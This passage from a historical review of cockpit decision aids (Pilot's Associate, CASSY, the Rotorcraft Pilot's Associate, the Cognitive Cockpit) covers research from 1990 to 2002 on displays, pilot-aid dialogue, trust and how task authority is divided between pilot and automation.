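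Zenyuh and colleagues' landing-gear rule suggests the best reply, which is that an aid does not need all of an expert's knowledge to be useful. The objection is therefore weak against an aid that checks for a few known dangers, but much stronger against one that is supposed to understand what an expert is doing, because experts are most likely to depart from the rules when something unusual is happening. Pilots seem to have seen this too, since one of the principles they gave Search Technology was that they should be able to turn off error monitoring when doing something unconventional.

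### What learned models change

Brander suggested in 1990 that neural networks might be the right technology for assessing situations, because experts cannot explain how they recognise them. Learned models have since removed much of the need for such explanations, because a network can learn from recorded flights without anyone stating a rule. By 2026, general-purpose language models could also read technical manuals, write software and carry out long tasks, so a designer no longer has to begin with an empty knowledge base. A model trained on many texts about flying can suggest many more reasons for a slowdown than an engineer would have entered in a graph by hand. The pilot can also say, "I'm slowing down so I can speed up past the radar", without using a fixed vocabulary of goals.

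This makes ordinary knowledge of the task much easier to obtain, but it helps less with knowledge that nobody has recorded. Air forces keep their current tactics secret, and major air battles are rare. Amalberti and Champigneux pointed out that opponents in combat constantly invent new strategies and that a new aid changes the pilot's job. Past data don't cover the enemy's next tactic or how pilots will fly once they have the aid. Clare and colleagues had the same problem with their future helicopter.

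Knowledge of the partner remains difficult for a different reason. Two pilots with the same instruments can make the same movement and mean different things by it, because their beliefs or abilities differ. A model trained on many pilots learns what is usual. Training it further on one pilot's flights may help, but Stephen Selcon and Robert Taylor had warned in the Wright Laboratory volume that an interface that adapts to a person's behaviour can learn bad habits. For example, a model trained on the French novices might learn to follow the direct heading to the target.

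Learned models also make some errors harder to find. The engineer's missing parameter stayed hidden for a long time, but once someone suspected the plan, they could read it and see what it lacked. A trained network can't be read that way. A language model can give reasons for its advice in clear English, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice. In Levi and colleagues' system, by contrast, each plan came from an explanation that an engineer could inspect step by step.

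General reading helps the aid least with the division of work, because it cannot show whether this pilot expects the aid to move the fuel today. The crew has to agree on that before take-off or discuss it in flight, when a pilot busy enough to need the help may not have time.

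## Displays and dialogue between pilot and aid, 1990 to 1997

A pilot and an aid have to use screens, switches and speech in the cockpit to settle anything they did not agree on before take-off. Traditional displays show the state of the aircraft, such as its height, fuel and faults. A crew of two needs more information, because each member also has to keep track of the other.

Even for a simple fault, the test pilots in Wright Laboratory's 1990 volume wanted to hear how much roll to the right they had lost, not "port flap stuck at 15 degrees". A pilot who had to turn hard to escape an approaching missile would then know to turn left, without first working out how the stuck flap affected the aircraft. The ground crew will want the flap angle later, so the aid should keep a record of it.

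The same pilots wanted an unambiguous display of who was controlling what. A line of text may not be enough. Most of Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh's participants missed the failed takeover, although the screen had displayed a message about it. The researchers suggested that pilots might need pictures or dialogue as well as status labels, so that they could compare the aid's plans with their own expectations.

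In the 1990 volume, Norman Mitchell of British Aerospace described a tactical aid that ranks possible attacks and lets the pilot page through them before approving one. The screen then draws the chosen attack as a tunnel of rectangles to fly down. The speed at which the rectangles approach shows the pilot how fast to fly, and markers show when the missiles are in range. The pilot can see a turn coming and refuse it. The screen also has to show the aid's confidence, and pilots read words such as "high" and "low" faster than percentages.

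All of this competes for the pilot's visual attention. Jeremy Clare, also in the 1990 volume, estimated that people can take in about 12 displayed items a second if they have to recognise each one. At that rate, a pilot would need five seconds to read 60 items, during which an aircraft at 450 knots covers more than half a nautical mile. Clare proposed breaking the mission into tasks short enough to finish in one go, listing the information each decision needs, and setting a time for absorbing it. Designers could then test a single screen against that time before building the rest of the cockpit. Clare thought this was worth doing only where several tasks compete under time pressure.

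### What pilots and navigators say to each other

By 1993 Taylor and Selcon had used their 20-item teamwork audit to compare pilot-navigator crews with single-seat pilots and their avionics. The two kinds of crew differed significantly on only four items: two-way communication, shared initiative, common knowledge and trust. All four depend at least partly on communication, so A. T. Lucas, Selcon and three colleagues studied how human crews talk. Their paper appears in Wright Laboratory's edition of the 1994 Cambridge proceedings.

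They analysed videotapes of five RAF pilots and five navigators flying ground-attack missions in a Tornado simulator. The crews did not know that anyone would study their speech. Each mission had two attacks, with threats on the way, and ended in an emergency. The researchers sorted the crews' speech into five types:

- **Statement:** an unprompted report of a fact or of the current situation.
- **Confirmation:** a reply to a request for information.
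- **Assertion:** an unprompted declaration that someone is taking an action or should take it.
- **Question:** a request for information.
- **Discussion:** an exchange to examine or debate a problem.

Statements outnumbered the other four types of utterance combined. Navigators spoke about twice as often as pilots, averaging 11.9 utterances per type compared with 5.8, but with only ten people the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0505).

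Lucas and colleagues concluded that an aid in the navigator's place must regularly volunteer information. A computer that already has the fuel state and the range to the target can easily produce a statement, but choosing when to make it is harder. Navigators know from training and experience what the pilot is doing, and so what the pilot needs to hear next.

This is better evidence for giving the aid initiative than for making it talk as much as a navigator. The researchers pointed out that some of the talk may have come from the Tornado's layout, because a navigator has to read out anything the pilot's screens do not show. An aid can put it on those screens. The researchers also took the absence of contradictions and the small number of discussions as signs of trust. But the crews may just have been busy, and none of the five types was a contradiction.

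### One fault, many warnings

Airliners had the opposite problem of presenting too much information unprompted. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and the 747 had 455, and a single failure could set off many of them. Manufacturers had responded with "quiet and dark" flight decks, which show nothing while everything is normal. Ovenden and Starr, who designed the fuzzy-logic warning system, pointed out that crews then lose the readings that would have shown a problem developing.

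Their system used descriptions of how each working part behaves, rather than a list of everything that could go wrong. A fuel pump, for example, should give normal pressure if the tank has fuel, the pump is on and its electrical supply is live. Otherwise the pressure should be low. The software compared this expectation with the sensor reading. If the electrical supply had failed and the pressure was low, the pump was behaving as it should, so the software reported one electrical fault to the crew instead of a string of warnings.

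Fuzzy logic also let the system give earlier warning. A conventional alarm sounds only when the pressure is fully low. Ovenden and Starr's system could detect a reading that was partly low, say 0.6 normal and 0.4 low, and report whether it was getting worse.

The system then compiles a checklist, which for a single fault matches the one in the crew's handbook. For several faults, the handbook's separate procedures may contradict each other or together switch off something essential, so the system works out a combined list. If an engine catches fire, the crew has to shut it down, which also stops its generator. The system therefore adds steps to start the auxiliary power unit (a small backup engine) and reroute the electricity, and shows them before the crew shuts anything down. It groups the steps by purpose, such as making the engine safe or resetting the electrics.

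Ovenden and Starr considered giving each goal a numerical weight but chose a fixed order of importance, partly because pilots could follow that reasoning even if they disagreed with it. The system would show the crew what a fault meant for the aircraft, but it had no information about the flight's destination. It would give the same advice about a slow hydraulic leak ten minutes from landing as at the start of an ocean crossing, when the leak matters much more. Ovenden and Starr expected the design to build trust, but they reported no measurements of crews using it.

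### Choosing what to show by counting the pilot's work

Frank Oates of GEC Avionics tried to match the display to how much work the pilot could handle. Oates's Intelligent Displays Manager, a demonstrator described in the 1990 volume, had two cooperating expert systems. One estimated what the pilot believed was happening, using scripts of typical missions that the builders had drawn up with aircrew. The other estimated the pilot's workload and chose the information, the symbols and the screen.

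The builders divided the work of a two-person crew into 13 tasks, each with a priority and a number of workload units. The units were arbitrary, but 65 represented a typical maximum for one pilot. In a "bounce", an attack by enemy fighters, the tasks add up to 121 units. Controlling the aircraft and delivering weapons take 20 each, getting into position against the attacker takes 15, and avoiding the ground takes 8, for a total of 63. The next task, monitoring the weapons and jamming equipment, would add 15 and exceed the pilot's maximum, so the manager shows only what the pilot needs for the first four tasks. Oates thought that an intelligent aircraft should take over the others.

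This is a sensible way to reduce clutter if the estimate is right, but such a sharp cut-off cannot be justified when the units are arbitrary. With a limit of 80, the pilot would also have seen the weapons and jamming equipment. The demonstrator also could not detect that a pilot was tired or injured. It took up to three seconds to choose a display, although Oates thought it should update the choice about every half second.

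Nobody evaluated the manager rigorously. It was designed to show pilots less information, but aircrew who saw it mostly asked for more, in greater detail, including prompts at important moments, such as a reminder to arm the weapons before an attack. Oates thought the demonstrator had raised their expectations.

### A fighter pilot playing the aid

John Olson, Richard Lynch and two colleagues at McDonnell Douglas had experienced fighter pilots play the electronic crewmember, to get around the limits of existing software. Their simulator, described in the 1994 volume, had two ten-inch-square screens side by side. Each message from the aid appeared on a central line and was also spoken, and the pilot could then open a window for details. The aid's advice was always in magenta, a colour other displays rarely used, so pilots could tell it from ordinary aircraft data.

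In one scripted event, the aid reports a failed generator and requests permission to restart it. It then diagnoses a fuel leak, and the next picture shows the resulting limits on manoeuvring and afterburner use. A third picture shows the leak's location and rate and a recommendation to use idle power. The aid keeps the pictures in order, and the pilot opens each one when ready.

Pilots liked voice control best. In a typical ten-minute mission they had 600 exchanges with the aid, 500 of them by voice. When a screen became crowded, they spent little time trying to interpret it and asked for the most important item. They wanted several simple pictures and an easy way to remove each one, but removing them was difficult because pilots had to tell the aid which picture they meant.

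The simulated crew had 600 exchanges in ten minutes, or one every second. At the rate Search Technology had observed in experienced human crews, there would have been 40 to 60. The McDonnell Douglas script was unusually eventful, but the difference suggests that the simulated crew lacked the tacit understanding of a good human crew. Because a fighter pilot played the aid, it could interpret vague requests and notice misunderstandings. The trial is therefore good evidence of what pilots wanted from a conversation, but not of what a computer could provide in 1994.

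Pilots who trusted the aid seldom looked at the alternatives to its main recommendation. Olson, Lynch and their colleagues counted this as time saved, but skipping the alternatives also removes a chance to catch a bad recommendation.

### One exchange under the principles of interaction

In the 1994 volume, Zenyuh and colleagues at Search Technology discussed the rules an aid needs for when to talk to the pilot. They began with a common complaint from pilots: "What is the system doing to me now?" The complaint was about automation such as flight management systems, which can navigate an airliner, steer it and set its thrust. Pilots turn on these functions with a button, but a function can disengage when the pilot moves another control or the aircraft reaches a preset value. The crew may have only small lights to show which functions are still working together. Zenyuh and colleagues wrote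 that nobody would accept such cryptic behaviour from a human crew member.

Their principles require the aid to follow the pilot's lead and let the pilot overrule it at any time. They also noted that when a pilot's instruction conflicts with the crew's goals, a good crew member states the problem and asks for confirmation. The team applied its ideas in Hazard Monitor, a prototype that checks for expected actions at set points in a flight. It can respond at several levels, from continued monitoring to a warning.

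One of its checks concerns the altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure. In the United States, pilots use the local pressure setting below 18,000 feet and a standard setting above it, so that aircraft at high altitude all measure height the same way. If an airliner takes off where the pressure is half an inch of mercury below standard and the pilot forgets to change the setting, the altimeter will be wrong by about 500 feet, half the usual vertical gap between airliners.

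Monitoring starts when the wheels leave the runway. At 17,500 feet the local altimeter setting is still correct, so the aid only highlights it. At 18,500 feet the pilot still has not changed it, and the aid gives a short spoken warning, "Altimeter, standard." It does not need to determine whether the pilot is busy or has forgotten. The pilot changes the setting, and the aid says nothing more. If the pilot had replied "Leave it", the aid would have had to comply.

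The pilot then tells the aid to fly to a waypoint but gets the name wrong. The aid reports that it cannot find the waypoint, asks for confirmation, and keeps to the present route until the pilot answers. Once the pilot corrects the name, the aid repeats it before turning, so the pilot knows what the aircraft is about to do.

These messages add little work, and the pilot can check the reason for each one. The method is much less useful when nobody can specify the right action in advance, as in most air combat.

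### How much to tell the pilot, and when

The British Aerospace test pilots wanted the aid to tell them what it was doing, or to ask first, but thought this might increase their workload.

For routine systems, they wanted silence unless a change affected the aircraft's performance, and a record they could look at later. This eliminates most messages, but the early signs of trouble may have passed by the time performance changes, a drawback that Ovenden and Starr also found in quiet and dark flight decks. The French pilots would also lose their temperature check. It seems better to use a threshold only for interruptions and keep the readings available to pilots.

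Most of the test pilots also liked the idea of an aid that held messages until they would not be distracting. This suits messages that can wait, unlike a missile warning. If the aid moves fuel during a fight without affecting how the aircraft handles, the pilot can hear about it afterwards. But to detect when the pilot is free, the aid needs an estimate of workload like Oates's, and workload is harder to determine than how long a message stays useful. Some messages will also be out of date before a quiet moment comes.

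Speech allows pilots to keep looking outside. Reiner Onken and Thomas Wittig's ASPIO, an assistant for a lone pilot flying on instruments, exchanged spoken messages with the pilot, using phrases like those of an airline pilot and copilot. According to their paper in the 1990 volume, it compared the pilot's actions with those it expected and told the pilot when they differed. It also recommended route changes, which took effect unless the pilot corrected them. The pilot didn't have to reply to accept a change, but a change would also take effect if the pilot didn't hear the recommendation.

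Pilots can't skim speech as they can a screen, and a computer may misrecognise what they say. John Reising cited experiments in which a program recognised conversational commands with 99% accuracy. If each of the 500 voice exchanges in the McDonnell Douglas mission had contained one command, that program would have got about five of them wrong in ten minutes. The designers of the French Copilote Electronique preferred speech to written messages but warned against saturating the pilot with it.

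In the 1990 volume, Wolfgang Herbst of the German manufacturer MBB described the company's aid for long-range air combat. It gave its main advice without words, through a moving symbol that showed pilots how to manoeuvre. The symbol appeared on the head-up display, which pilots can read while looking forward through the windscreen, and a separate screen showed the tactical situation. German Air Force pilots flew about 300 simulated engagements, periodically changing sides, and soon learned to interpret the symbol's movements. The aid doubled the ratio of enemy losses to their own against other fighters, and increased it sixfold against fighters escorting intruders. The aid also operated the sensors, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the display, but the trial is strong evidence that an aid can be useful with little verbal communication.

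### Does the aid have to seem human?

In the 1994 volume, Reising asked whether people outside the cockpit would trust the crew more if they could not tell that one member was a machine. The question comes from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with hidden respondents and tries to identify the machine.

Reising concluded that passing the test would not be enough. In an example of Turing's, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. To imitate a person, the machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. An aid that imitated human delays and errors would pass as human but be worse at its job. Reising expected outsiders to trust the crew once they had seen it consistently make correct decisions.

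Reising wanted the aid's displays to match how pilots think. For example, a picture of a fuel valve should show a lever in line with the pipe when fuel is flowing and across the pipe when it is not, even if the real valve is electronic and has no lever. Reising also cited a study by Steiner and Camacho in which pilots did equally well with text and icons on simple displays but better with icons on complex ones.

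Later experiments suggest that a human-sounding voice can itself be a risk. *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2022) reported three studies using a traffic-control simulator. The first compared spoken and written messages from a software teammate, the second had the operator speak to it, and the third added the reasons for its advice. Voice improved people's performance and decisions and made the pair feel more like a team. But a human voice encouraged people to adopt the software's recommendations, and only the added reasons kept them from trusting it too much. The effect on situation awareness is less clear, because scores on a standard test were unexpectedly low and Bogg questioned whether the test was valid.

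These results support giving reasons, but the operator has to see or hear them. Simpson and Brander's naval operators rarely looked at the available explanations, whereas Bogg put the reasons into the spoken messages. "Turn left, missile site ahead" takes only about a second longer to hear than "Turn left", and the pilot can check whether the site is there.

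## Prototypes in simulator and flight trials, 1994 to 2005

At the third workshop, in Cambridge in September 1994, aircrew were willing to accept an electronic crewmember if it brought no surprises and they stayed in charge. They also wanted designers to involve them as early as possible. Software designers said that many parts of an electronic crewmember already existed, but nobody had integrated them or knew whether the whole would run in real time. The human factors specialists were more optimistic and, according to the summary in Wright Laboratory's Cambridge proceedings, thought the technology for the planned displays, controls and decision aids was already available. The automation specialists replied that this might be true on the surface, but many problems remained, including how to support such systems in service.

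Some participants were losing patience with the slow progress. One question on the workshop's list was when the field would decide what it was building and "stop re-inventing the EC wheel". A discussion group blamed the lack of progress over the previous four years on a lack of continuity in research and of agreed design aims. It recommended starting with an aid that only looked after the health of the aircraft's systems, and adding to it as pilots came to trust it. Another group argued that crews mainly needed better information, and that an electronic crewmember was only one way to provide it. After seeing videos of the Pilot's Associate and a German system called CASSY, the group thought it was not necessarily the best way.

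### Decisions the crew should never be trusted with

One of the 43 questions on the organisers' opening list was whether there were decisions that a pilot and an electronic crewmember should never be trusted with, even together. It was not among the 41 questions that the discussion groups finally ranked, so the workshop produced no list of such decisions.

Group Captain Miller's keynote came closest to an answer. He would let a machine decide alone on routine tasks, where mistakes were tolerable, but wanted both person and machine involved when lives were at risk. As a Tornado squadron commander, he had allowed crews to fly low through bad weather using terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor the system and override it. He would not have trusted the electronics alone. For tasks between the routine and the life-threatening, he suggested a range of predictable levels of automation.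 He also warned against always choosing the cautious level, because a pilot who has to check everything will be overloaded.

Commanders sometimes required pilots to identify a target by eye before opening fire, in case the sensors had wrongly labelled it hostile. Miller doubted that a more accurate aid would make this rule unnecessary, because rules of engagement are also the politicians' last means of controlling events on the battlefield. He expected trustworthy systems to give commanders more confidence of success but not to give crews much more freedom. If he was right, some decisions will remain outside the crew's authority however accurate the crew becomes.

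### CASSY in busy airspace

CASSY, the Cockpit Assistant System, came from the German armed forces' university in Munich and the manufacturer Dornier. Marc Gerlach and Reiner Onken, who described it in Wright Laboratory's Cambridge proceedings, began with two requirements. The aid must first guide the crew's attention to the most urgent task. If the crew is still overburdened, the aid must then use technical means to turn the situation into one they can handle normally. Gerlach and Onken thought existing automation had attempted only part of the second step, because no machine could assess a situation well enough to perform the first.

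Suppose an air traffic controller tells the crew to leave their planned route. CASSY can receive the instruction over a data link or pick it up when the pilot reads it back. It then goes through these steps:

1. The flight planner works out a new route, which the crew can accept or change.
2. Another module lists the actions that the route requires. It takes them from pilot handbooks and traffic regulations, and adjusts them to the individual pilot's habits.
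3. A third module compares these actions with what the aircraft is doing. If the difference is too large, it checks whether the pilot might have a known reason, such as avoiding a thunderstorm or abandoning a landing.
4. If it finds a reason, CASSY makes a new plan. If not, it warns the pilot, and a dialogue manager ensures that the most important message comes first.

In June 1994, CASSY flew for eleven hours in a research aircraft of the German aerospace research establishment DLR, which had an experimental cockpit in its cabin. Crews flew on instruments from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hanover, broke off the landing at each airport and returned. The main purpose was to expose the system to dense air traffic control, which the simulator could not reproduce. Two pilots flew with CASSY, and Lufthansa pilots came along to observe or act as the second pilot.

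CASSY processed every instruction from the controllers and fitted their headings into the flight plan faster than existing flight management systems could. It detected both deliberate and genuine pilot errors. It rarely gave false warnings, and none were critical. The pilots liked the automatic planning and used speech mainly for complicated entries. For example, they could tune the radio by naming the station instead of entering its frequency.

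CASSY's flight trials went well beyond the Pilot's Associate, which had worked only in simulation. But Gerlach and Onken did not say how many errors CASSY caught or missed, and they reported no comparison flights without it. Civil instrument flying also suits this kind of aid, because published procedures specify most of what the pilot should do. Civil pilots have few common reasons to depart from those procedures, while fighter pilots have many more.

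CASSY's military successor, CAMA, was designed for transport aircraft with two pilots. It made no decisions on its own and did nothing with the weapons systems unless the pilot ordered it. CAMA had also flown in trials by 2001.

### What nine aircrew would delegate

Britain's Mission Management Aid was a five-year project that began in 1988 and brought together the Ministry of Defence's research establishment and the country's main military avionics companies. Jo Davies of British Aerospace reported its final assessment in Wright Laboratory's Cambridge proceedings. The aid managed the aircraft's position, time, fuel and electronic warfare, which includes detecting threats and responding to them.

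These jobs overlap. If an aircraft has 48 nautical miles to go and six minutes left, it has to fly at 480 knots to be on time. The aid first checks whether that speed is allowed. If it is, the aid works out how much fuel the aircraft will burn and warns the pilot if none will be left for combat. Davies said aircrew did the same demanding calculation in their heads.

Nine aircrew with varied experience watched the aid handle a scripted attack on a power station in the Harz mountains. When the terrain navigation system deteriorated, the aid suggested flying higher above the ground. When headquarters delayed the attack by three minutes, it suggested circling. It released chaff and flares by itself and armed the weapons automatically near the target. The aircrew then chose whether the aid should do each task without telling the pilot, do it and report, or wait for an instruction.

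They were happy for the aid to do basic monitoring without telling them. Eight of the nine wanted it to wait for an instruction before changing the route, and two pointed out that it ignored factors they would consider, such as the weather. For most other tasks they chose "do it and report". Three were concerned about letting the aid handle the defences and two about automatic arming.

Davies concluded that the crews readily accepted the aid's responsibility for time and fuel, but almost unanimously resisted this for position and electronic warfare. The figures support this for position but are less clear for electronic warfare, since only one person wanted the defences to wait for an instruction. The British Aerospace test pilots had also been willing to let an aid release flares if it told them. The nine aircrew were reacting to a demonstration they could not control, so the assessment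 measured their opinions rather than how well they would work with the aid.

They would also have preferred to change the route themselves and have the aid check it for time, fuel and threats. This would suit experts who decide the way George Brander described, because they usually already have a response in mind.

### Copilote Electronique and the problem of many builders

The French defence procurement agency started the Copilote Electronique in 1986 and hoped to have such systems in combat aircraft by about 2010. In spring 1994 it funded a three-year phase that was to end with a ground simulation of the Rafale fighter on low-level strike and escort missions. The simulation did not have to meet strict real-time limits.

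Five companies divided the work. SAGEM handled the health of the aircraft, Sextant Avionique handled the mission, Matra handled air threats, and Dassault Electronique handled ground threats. Dassault Aviation handled the assessment of the pilot and the cockpit interface. In Wright Laboratory's Cambridge proceedings, Thierry Joubert and colleagues admitted that this division was difficult because the concept was still vague, and risky because each company had its own goals and methods. They feared ending up with good functions that did not fit together. Expert systems in the Pilot's Associate had already given contradictory advice, and the French team had exchanged experience with Lockheed's engineers to avoid similar problems. The team planned to use a common language for plans and goals so that every module could tailor its advice to what the pilot was trying to do.

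The team also adopted rules from IMASSA, the French institute of aerospace medicine, whose studies had shown how much reconnaissance pilots depend on thinking ahead. The aid should help pilots anticipate events instead of only reacting to them, and it should account for differences in their skill and for its own limits. It should not search for the perfect answer if the pilot would have no time to understand it, so a slightly longer route that makes sense at a glance may be better than an optimal one that needs an explanation.

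Joubert and colleagues were writing at the start of the new phase, so these were intentions, not findings. They had learned from earlier prototypes, however, that building a quick version and repeatedly improving it with experts produced promising demonstrations but not software that anyone could maintain or fit into an aircraft. They therefore wanted a proper overall design first.

### Ten years of lessons from associate systems

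In Wright Laboratory's Cambridge proceedings, Christopher Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell reviewed a decade of work on "associates", their term for aids like the Pilot's Associate. They thought knowledge engineering was perhaps the largest obstacle to putting one into service. Their learning tool had made writing new plans much quicker, but pilots and squadrons differed more than they had expected. They concluded that a general-purpose associate offering substantial help would be impossible, and that any associate in service would have to be easy to modify.

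The researchers had learned from work on a helicopter aid to distinguish a possible plan from one under way. If the crew could attack a target but have not decided to, they need to know whether the attack would succeed and how soon they must decide. Once they begin, they need the information to carry it out. An aid that displays both kinds of information for every possible plan will overwhelm them.

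Miller and Riley were also considering aids for larger groups. An oil refinery may have 30 or more operators, but they share a goal and a chain of command, so a single aid could serve them all. It might also give orders to some of them on the supervisor's authority. An aid is harder to define for a hospital than for a refinery or an aircraft, which has a captain, because doctors, clerks and patients have different goals and no common chain of command. For hospitals, Miller and Riley proposed separate aids that would negotiate with one another and refer any disputes they couldn't settle to people.

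Their last question was whether people would use an associate at all. No associate had been in use long enough to tell, so Riley ran four experiments with a simple computer game. Players did two tasks at once and could hand one to the computer whenever they liked. Riley varied the workload, the task's difficulty and the automation's reliability, and offered a cash prize for the best score. Two experiments used students and two used airline pilots.

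Reliability and task complexity strongly affected how often people used the automation, but workload did not. This counts against part of Riley's 1990 model, in which high workload lowers a pilot's self-confidence and so increases reliance on the machine. Students preferred manual control and quickly switched the automation off when it failed, while over a third of the airline pilots kept using it throughout the failures. When Riley made the consequences of errors more serious in the last experiment, pilots relied on the automation less, but only after it had failed a second time.

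Years of working with reliable autopilots may have taught the pilots to leave automation on, but pilots and students differ in other ways, and a game cannot reproduce the consequences of a failure in flight. Each person seemed to follow a simple strategy based on a few factors, but the factors varied from person to person. An aid designed to be safe for the average user may therefore be unsafe for people who never switch it off or never switch it on.

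### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was the largest of these programmes, under an $80 million contract. It was meant for a two-person attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Christopher Miller, 1999) described its Cockpit Information Manager, which selected what each crew member would see.

The manager used a network of all the tasks the crew could perform in the aircraft. Planners adapted the network to the mission before take-off. During the flight, events and the crew's actions changed the status of tasks to expected, active or complete, and the manager rearranged the screens to suit the active tasks.

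While a crew flies towards the area they are to scout, for example, their map covers a wide area and shows the route and its waypoints. The sensors then detect an unexpected enemy vehicle, and the detection activates a task called "actions on contact". The map zooms in on the vehicle, replaces most of the navigation symbols with threat symbols, and shows the area the enemy can hit. If the crew decide to attack, the copilot may get a weapons page in place of the flight page. When the aid recommends a firing position, it opens the explanation where it will cover as little of the map as possible.

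Sensors could not detect some threats, such as rifle fire, so the system had to infer enemy contact from the crew's behaviour, for example if they began to dodge, turn their weapons and use the radio. Because these inferences could be wrong, the designers gave the crew a way to see and correct them.

Each pilot had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of the main instrument panel. They showed, in words, what the system took to be the current mission phase, the pilot's most important task, the copilot's and its own. If the crew had come under fire but the first button still showed the flight to the scouting area, a pilot could press it and enter the right task, and the screens would change to match. The crew could cancel a false alarm in the same way.

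This addressed a weakness of earlier intent inference. The French pilot who slowed down before a dash past a radar could not tell that an aid had wrongly classified the slowdown as saving fuel until it offered the wrong help. With the four buttons, a pilot could see such a mistake and correct it without a conversation. However, the buttons showed only the name of a task, not why the system had chosen it.

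Boeing tested the system in its full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Four two-pilot crews took part after an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours in the classroom. Each crew flew 14 short missions and four full ones of 60 to 90 minutes, half of them with the associate and half without. The comparison was fair because the crews had the same advanced sensors and other equipment in both conditions. The order of the full missions varied between crews so practice would not favour either condition.

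The pilots' average workload score was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They also rated their own effectiveness over half a point higher with it on a five-point scale. They rated the information on the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4, where 4 meant "of considerable use". They thought the system frequently detected when they were responding to a contact, but it sometimes registered a response when they meant to continue past the threat. They occasionally had to correct its displays. Even so, all eight left every display function on throughout the full missions, although they could have turned any of them off.

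Miller suggested that the pilots tolerated these mistakes because the system was predictable and the buttons displayed its assumptions. This is plausible, but no crew flew with the associate but without the buttons, so the trial could not isolate the buttons' effect. The figures are the pilots' own ratings, and they are less certain than they look because the analysis treated the eight pilots as independent, although they flew in pairs and each pair shared its successes and failures. Objective measurements of the pilots' performance were still being analysed when Miller wrote.

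The trial also left out much of what would make the system a crewmember. The designers had intended it to divide tasks among the two pilots and the automation, but did not have the time or money to include this feature. Intent inference worked only for "actions on contact". The results therefore show that pilots liked an aid that managed their displays and found their work easier with it, but not how they would have reacted to an aid that took over tasks.

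The system, developed to help two pilots, later flew for about two hours in a modified Apache Longbow helicopter, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate completes first flight in Apache Longbow*. When the contract ended after six years, the Army and Boeing passed the results to Boeing's programme for an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*.

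### The Cognitive Cockpit and its contracts

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year Ministry of Defence project at Farnborough, addressed the division of tasks between pilot and decision aid. It aimed to adapt the help a fast-jet pilot received to the pilot's condition as well as the mission. Taylor, Brown and Dickson described its three parts in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*. The first assessed the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. The second, the Cognition Monitor, estimated how well the pilot was coping. The third compared the findings of the other two with the mission plan and managed the tasks and displays.

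The Cognition Monitor combined physical signs, such as brain activity, heart rate and blinking, with the pilot's behaviour, the pilot's own reports and the state of the flight. No single sign is enough to identify overload, since a fast heartbeat might also come from hard manoeuvring or fear. Overload is more likely if the pilot has also stopped answering the radio and is staring at the map while the aircraft descends.

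A scheme called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) governed how much the computer could do. For each task, the pilot agreed a "contract" that set the normal level of autonomy and the conditions under which it could change. There were six levels, with names borrowed from the army's terms for supporting fire:

| Level | Name | The computer | The pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Does nothing | Does the whole task |
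| 1 | At call | Advises only when asked | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Offers advice | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 3 | In support | Offers advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Announces an action and carries it out | Can revoke it |
| 5 | Automatic | Does the whole task | Can interrupt |

As in the earlier scheme of ten operational relationships, the main boundary is between level 3, where the aid needs the pilot's approval to act, and level 4, where it acts unless the pilot objects.

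Taylor and colleagues gave chaff release as an example. Its normal setting was level 5, so if a missile radar locked on, the computer would release chaff without asking. The contract also allowed the task to drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. One possible trigger was having less than 30% of the chaff left, such as 17 bundles out of 60. At level 4, the computer would announce each release and the pilot could stop it, perhaps to save chaff for the flight home. At level 2, it would recommend a release, but the pilot would have to carry it out. At level 0, the pilot would handle the chaff alone.

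A display listed pending, active and just-completed tasks, with each task's current level and the levels it could change to. Pilots could also look up the reasons for a change. They could set the levels before the flight and change them in the air by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick. The computer could change the levels only under rules the pilot had agreed to.

PACT was a sensible compromise in the old dispute over whether the division of work should change in flight. It allowed changes, but only within limits that the pilot had set on the ground. However, ten tasks with four permitted levels each, as chaff release had, would allow more than a million combinations, too many to rehearse. The pilot would have to rely on the display during a fight, when there is least time to read it. Some changes also depended on the Cognition Monitor's estimate of the pilot's state.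 A cockpit panel showed that estimate, so these changes were easier to understand than they would have been under the 1990 schemes, but a pilot still could not easily predict when the estimate would cross a threshold.

The project ended with a demonstration to the Ministry of Defence on 23 March 2001. In the scenario, an unexpected threat forced the pilot, who was already busy, to use the defences and find a new route. Taylor and colleagues considered the demonstration proof that the approach was feasible. That is a more modest claim than the workload result from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which came from comparing workload with and without the aid.

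They then proposed using the same technology against spatial disorientation, in which pilots misjudge their aircraft's position or movement. If an aircraft accelerates with its nose down, for example, the forces on the pilot's inner ear can make the flight feel level. A pilot looking at a map may not notice the descent. Disorientation accounted for 20.2% of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000. These disorientation accidents killed 60 people and cost over $1.4 billion.

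The most dangerous kind of disorientation is the kind pilots don't notice. It is also the hardest for the Cognition Monitor to detect, because a pilot who feels fine shows few signs of stress, so the evidence has to come mainly from the aircraft's height, attitude and path. For this kind, Taylor and colleagues suggested warning the pilot and raising ground-collision avoidance from level 2 to level 3. But at level 3 the computer still needs the pilot's permission to act, and a pilot who is unaware of the danger may not give it. They reserved level 4, at which the computer acts unless the pilot stops it, for pilots who already knew they were disoriented. The plan therefore depends on the warning making the pilot aware of the danger. Their suggestion that cognitive automation could save the 60 lives and $1.4 billion also assumes it would prevent every such accident.

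### What reached service, and why the rest did not

No air force adopted any of these prototypes as a standard electronic crewmember, but several of the functions that their designers wanted did reach operational aircraft. Taylor and colleagues had followed one idea since the late 1980s, a "safety net" that would take control if a pilot became incapacitated. By 2002 the following parts of it were in service:

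- equipment that automatically protects aircrew against high g-forces
- systems that combine sensor data, assess the situation and support mission decisions
- better controls and displays
- flight controls that keep the aircraft within its limits, and systems that warn of the ground or other aircraft and help avoid collisions.

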